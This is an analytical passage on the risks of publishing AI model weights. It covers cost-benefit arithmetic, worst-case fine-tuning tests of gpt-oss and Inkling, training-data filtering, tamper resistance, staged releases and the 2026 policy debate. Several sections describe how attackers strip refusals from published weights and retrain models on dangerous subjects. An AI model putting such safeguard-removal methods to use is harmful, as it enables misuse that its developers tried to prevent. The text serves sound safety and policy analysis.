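The power to withdraw is worth 14 units, the difference between the hosted total of +4 and the published total of −10. Over the first period alone, neither form of release looks worthwhile. Hosting becomes worthwhile later because the developer keeps the model available only if it turns out to be harmless. Each further period would add 9 units to the hosted total and subtract another 5 from the published total.

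Now suppose the developer publishes the weights and a recall removes a share *r* of the copies after the first period. If the model is harmful, the remaining copies do 150(1 − *r*) units of harm and bring 10(1 − *r*) of benefit. This happens one time in ten, so the total is

4 − 14(1 − *r*).

Publishing the model is better than not releasing it only if *r* is above 71%. If *r* is 62%, the completion rate of American car recalls, the total is −1.3. A recall of weights would probably have a lower completion rate.

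The same formula applies to a hosted model if *r* is the chance that the developer notices the harm and acts on it. A developer that fails to do this for 38% of harmful models also ends up at −1.3. Hosting a model therefore loses most of its advantage if the developer doesn't monitor it.

Other assumptions can reverse the verdict on publishing:

| Assumption | Hosted | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | +4 | −10 |
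| The harm is 30 per period instead of 150 | +16 | +14 |
| Publishing doubles the benefit to 20 per period | +4 | +10 |
| Existing models already make 90% of the harm possible | +17.5 | +17 |
| Existing models already provide 90% of both the harm and the benefit | +0.4 | −1 |

When the harm is 30, hosting is only slightly better than publishing, and publishing becomes the better choice if it brings more than one extra unit of benefit per period. Many small or specialized models probably have harms this low. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models are about 400 times larger than others, so a single rule for all of them makes little sense.

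Developers often defend a release by pointing out that equally dangerous models are already available. As the last two rows show, this is a good defense if the new model is much more useful than those models. If it is similar to them, releasing it adds little harm but also little benefit, and is still a bad bet.

### Testing the model as an attacker could alter it

Tests of the finished model are a poor basis for estimating the 10% in the example, because an attacker can strip the safeguards from published weights and then train the model further in a dangerous subject. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend judging an open-weight model by the most a well-funded group could get it to do. They would also set the danger threshold lower than for a hosted model, since anyone can obtain the weights.

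OpenAI ran the best-documented test of this kind before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025. It had postponed the release in July for more safety testing, according to the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could train the model to reach "High" capability, the lower of its two danger thresholds, in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. It also wanted to know whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

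*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers modified a model as an attacker might. They assumed the attacker had technical skill, good data and at least $1 million for computing, but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They first made a version that almost never refused requests. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology, with access to a web browser, and another at cybersecurity, using 264 practice hacking challenges.

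| Subject | Compared with OpenAI's o3, a hosted model below the High level | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's four tests | One point better on one test, worse on the other three | Generally the best, often by a small margin |
| Biology, four outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio | About the same on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
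| Cybersecurity | No better on any test | Not compared |

The extra training helped much more in biology than in cybersecurity. In simulated computer networks, every version failed every task unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but making them against a live system would probably alert its owner.

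OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level even after this training, and the company released the model. The comparison with other open models was somewhat biased against gpt-oss, because the researchers did not give those models the same training. In other respects, the study may have underestimated the risk, because its training sets were fairly small, its tools were simple, and most of the biology questions were harmless stand-ins for the real tasks. When a team fails to bring out a dangerous skill, it shows only that the team's own methods failed, and attackers will have better tools in later years.

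Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. In July 2026 the American company Thinking Machines described one for its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the company trained versions of the models to comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no help with weapons or cyberattacks beyond what existing open models offered. Four outside organizations also tested Inkling for misuse, harm to vulnerable users, dangerous knowledge, and attempts to escape human control.

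These tests were broader than OpenAI's, but the worst-case part seems less demanding. Thinking Machines describes removing refusals, whereas OpenAI also trained its model to become more dangerous. Thinking Machines' post also reports conclusions without scores. The company does raise the useful question of whether a model makes an existing danger easier to exploit. A model with no more knowledge than its rivals could still help more attackers if it is easier to customize or can interpret photographs of their equipment.

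### Protection built into the weights

Some researchers try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each, a small size by current standards. For some models, they first filtered the training text, using software to search for terms linked to biological threats. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents used in the main phase of training. A gentler version passed some of the suspect documents to a second program, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

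The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons, and no worse on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material. The models still resisted after 10,000 training steps (small adjustments to the weights) on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Safeguards that developers add after training failed after less than a tenth as much training. Some of those safeguards also wore off when the researchers trained the models on ordinary encyclopedia text, which had no such effect on the filtered models. Many businesses adapt a model to their own documents, and they could weaken such added safeguards by accident.

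However, filtering does little when a user pastes in a scientific paper that contains the answer, because a filtered model can read it as well as any other. *Deep Ignorance* found that a second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous material, mostly solved this problem. But no combination of defenses held when the attacker both trained the model further and supplied the text. The researchers point out that someone who can find the right paper could also read it without a model. A novice might still need the model to explain it.

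The longest attacks in the study took about 17 hours on two chips. A group with the budget that OpenAI imagined could continue for much longer, so the results show that filtering makes an attack harder, but not how much harder.

OpenAI had less success with filtering. It removed some hazardous text from the training data of gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets by about half. The model still did as well in biology as expected from its general ability, so the cuts had no visible effect. One plausible reason is that a model can learn a subject from half the usual material, whereas the *Deep Ignorance* filter tried to remove nearly all of it. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering works best when developers remove a whole field of science. Filtering works poorly against toxic language or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Nobody yet knows whether it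 can work for cybersecurity, where defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers.

Developers can also train a finished model to resist tampering. Inventors of these methods often report that their safeguards survive thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training. When other researchers attack the same safeguards, the best survive only several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge or fluency. Even several thousand steps might take an attacker only minutes and cost only tens of dollars. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common test to replace inventors' claims. Its first round covered 21 models under nine kinds of attack.

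A newer idea is to confine dangerous skills to a separate part of the model during training, so that the developer can leave that part out of the published version. Tse and colleagues report that this method has worked only at small scale so far. If it works for large models, a developer could publish the rest of the model and keep the dangerous part on its own servers for vetted customers.

### Releasing in stages

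OpenAI tried a staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator. It feared that people would use the model for spam and fake news, so it published only the smallest version in February, followed by larger ones in May and August. In November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse, it published the full model, which was about 12 times the size of the first. By then two computer scientists had already published their own model of the same size, so waiting longer would have achieved little.

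Developers now tend to stage a release by gradually widening access rather than by releasing progressively larger models. Thinking Machines suggests starting with a hosted version for a small group, then opening it to the public under monitoring, and publishing the weights only if the evidence supports it. Before publishing the weights, the developer can also let customers train the hosted model further on the developer's servers. This reveals more about what people might do with the weights, while the developer can still cut off anyone who misuses the model.

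In the two-period example, suppose openness makes a harmless model worth 12 units per period instead of 10. The developer hosts the model in the first period and publishes it in the second only if it has proved harmless. The total is −5 + 0.9 × 12 = 5.8, which is better than hosting it throughout (+4) or publishing at once (−6).

This result depends on the hosted period revealing the danger. If it exposes only half of the harmful models, the developer publishes the other half, and the total falls to −1.1. Hosting is likely to miss the harms that appear once attackers remove the safeguards, so it should supplement worst-case testing rather than replace it.

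The most prominent recent case is Z.AI's GLM-5.3. On August 14, 2026, the company said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). It gave selected security partners access first. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which later wrote the open-weight framework with Z.AI, said that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before (eWeek, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*).

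Two weeks is very short for defenders. Z.AI also published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. If none had been fixed beforehand, programmers would have had to fix 174 a day to finish before the weights came out, and users would still have had to install the fixes. Some of this work may well have started earlier. But the company announced the length of the delay before it could know what the partners would find or how quickly anyone would act on it.

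Thinking Machines avoids a fixed timetable and says that its release stages need not end in publication. It says it hasn't yet decided what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, or what should stop a release. Until a developer writes down these criteria, outsiders can't tell whether a release is staged or just slow. Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones, with full release for green, restricted or staged release for yellow, and no release for red. But they recommend placing models by overall judgment, so two careful reviewers could put the same model in different zones.

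A developer can also take a middle course by publishing part of a model and keeping the rest on its servers, so that nobody can run the published part alone. Casper and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part, and that constant communication between the two parts slows the model down.

### Marginal risk and many small steps

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both relied heavily on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. This is the right measure for a single decision. Tse and colleagues would match the testing effort to the marginal risk, with the most intensive testing for models that surpass the best hosted ones and lighter checks for models well behind them.

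But releases can each pass this test and still add up to a large increase in risk. Suppose every new model gives attackers 5% more help than the best one already available, and every developer considers 5% acceptable. After 15 releases, attackers have about twice as much help as at the start (1.05^15 ≈ 2.08). Wallace and colleagues warn of this problem in their own method and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

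One remedy is to compare every release with a fixed baseline, such as the models available on a certain date, or with a level of danger that no published model may exceed. This standard should change when defenses improve, because better defenses can make an old capability less dangerous, but not merely because another developer publishes a more dangerous model.

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3, its own hosted model, to represent what attackers could already get through jailbreaks. OpenAI could patch o3 or switch it off, but it can't do either with gpt-oss, so a hosted model and an open-weight model with the same score don't pose the same long-term risk. The comparison with other open-weight models is fairer, since nobody can withdraw those either.

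If all the leading models score close to human experts on a test of dangerous knowledge, showing that a new model is no better than the rest also does little to establish whether any of them is safe. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that the best models of August 2025, some of them open, scored within five percentage points of human experts on OpenAI's test of practical know-how about biological threats.

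### How medicine handles treatments it can't reverse

Some gene therapies are also irreversible for the patient, because they use a modified virus to insert a working gene into the patient's cells and doctors can't take it out again. In two trials that began around 2000, doctors in Paris and London treated 20 children born without a working immune system. Most gained one, but five developed leukemia between two and six years later, because the inserted material had switched on genes that promote cancer, and one of the five died. The doctors would have missed all five cases if they had monitored the children for only a year.

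The FDA expects companies to follow patients for up to 15 years after treatments that permanently alter their DNA. Doctors examine the patients every year for the first five years, then contact them at least yearly for another ten. This follow-up lets doctors catch a cancer early, warn other patients and stop treating new ones, but it can't reverse the treatment.

An AI developer could make a similar promise before publishing a model's weights, and set aside money to keep testing the model and warning its users. The promise could last as long as people widely use the model or its derivatives, since fifteen years would be too long for a model that everyone abandons after one. Unlike a doctor, who can call patients from a list, the developer would have no list of the people using the model.

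Early gene-therapy trials have another protection that published weights lack. Doctors usually treat the first few patients one at a time, weeks apart. Each treatment is irreversible, but if a patient has a severe reaction, doctors can stop before treating the next. A developer that publishes weights makes an irreversible decision for everyone at once. The closest alternative is to first give the weights to a few recipients who agree not to share them, but one leak would remove that protection.

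### The case for open weights

The strongest case for publishing weights is that it has benefits a hosted service can't fully provide. Researchers need the weights to study a model's internal workings. According to Thinking Machines, such access led to the discovery of how shallow refusal training is, which developers of hosted models also needed to know. Published weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims without its permission. Developers could give researchers private access instead, but they would then choose who could scrutinize their models. Hanna Foerster of Cambridge told Hall that academics who study offensive hacking have much more trouble getting special access than those who study defense.

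Hospitals and law firms can run an open model on their own machines, without sending confidential records elsewhere. People can use one without a reliable internet connection, or adapt it to a language that no large company serves well. Competition also pushes down prices, and a customer who dislikes one host can use the same model with another.

An open-weight model also has no single owner who can take it away. The June 2026 suspension cut off every user of Claude Fable 5 over a dispute that didn't involve them. Soon after, the US government decided to restrict access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Z.AI's founder, Jie Tang, presented the open release of GLM-5.2 that June as partly a response to restrictions on American AI services (Dataconomy).

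In the two-period example, suppose there is a chance *q* that someone wrongly cuts off a harmless hosted model for the whole second period. The model's total then drops from 4 to 4 − 9*q*, so a 44% chance would wipe out the benefit of hosting. For a business that can't operate without the model, the loss could be far larger than the benefit it forgoes, and a much smaller chance would wipe out the benefit of hosting.

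### The July 2026 letter and the replies

In July 2026 these arguments became an industry campaign. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had come close to the best American ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Reports followed that the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. On July 24, dozens of companies signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". It had 235 corporate signatories by August 2, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed although they mostly sell closed models, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

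The signatories admit that modified weights are hard to trace and that a release is hard to reverse. They reply that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders can't see, and that relying on a few of them lets one failure affect everyone. They also argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many independent teams will find more flaws than one company can.

Three days later, Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He said the company had never called for a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He disputed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that in biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defense would take years to make and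 distribute. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* makes the same point about vaccines and says the balance generally favors attackers.

The two sides are partly discussing different threats, because the letter's security argument is mainly about software and Amodei's best example is a virus. Programmers can fix a software flaw and send the repair to millions of computers within days, so equal access may well help defenders. Nobody can update human immune systems that way, so the case for publishing a model strong in cybersecurity doesn't apply to one strong in virology.

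Participants in the debate also have commercial interests. Many signatories sell chips or computing power, or build products on open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. OpenAI's position is less clear. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that, less than a month after the letter appeared, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art.

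The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's worries about cybersecurity credible, but it doubts that restrictions would stop sophisticated attackers and thinks the restrictions may favor large AI companies. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable models from malicious people elsewhere. This is a strong objection to rules that apply in only one country. Amodei accepts part of it, saying that testing would have to be global to work and would need China's agreement.

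Requiring the same tests for open and closed models would also put open models at a disadvantage. For a fair test, testers have to remove an open model's safeguards first, but they can leave a hosted model's in place. If two models had the same dangerous skills, the hosted one could then pass while the open one failed and could not be published. For the most capable models, mandatory testing might therefore work much like a ban on open release, though one based on evidence about each model. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, could go further. It would require developers of the systems it covers to be able to shut them down, which the developer of an open-weight model can't do to other people's copies.

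### How far behind open models are

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open-weight models performed about as well at cybersecurity tasks as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months (AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). For general abilities, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the gap at four to eight months, based on external data.

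When models improve this fast, a gap of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. The institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3 and found it the best open-weight model yet at offensive cyber tasks, but far behind the leading American models, The Decoder reported. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block requests to develop attacks. GLM-5.3 came out a few weeks later and came close to matching the results from April of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. These comparisons cover only released or announced models, and the leading companies have stronger ones in-house.

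If a rival is ready to publish, a developer that withholds its weights may delay the spread of a capability by only months. That delay is most valuable when people use it to prepare, for example by patching software or persuading more DNA suppliers to screen their orders. *Beyond the Binary* warns against taking comfort from the lack of a catastrophe so far, because past models were less capable than the next ones will be.

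The gap also gives the developer of an open-weight model evidence that laboratory tests can't provide. By the time its model is ready, millions of people have often used a hosted model of similar ability for several months. The hosted model's developer knows what kinds of misuse people attempted and how often its filters stopped them. The blocked attempts are the best available evidence of what people would do with the same abilities and no filters. But companies would have to share these figures with their competitors, or at least with a government tester, before the weights are released.
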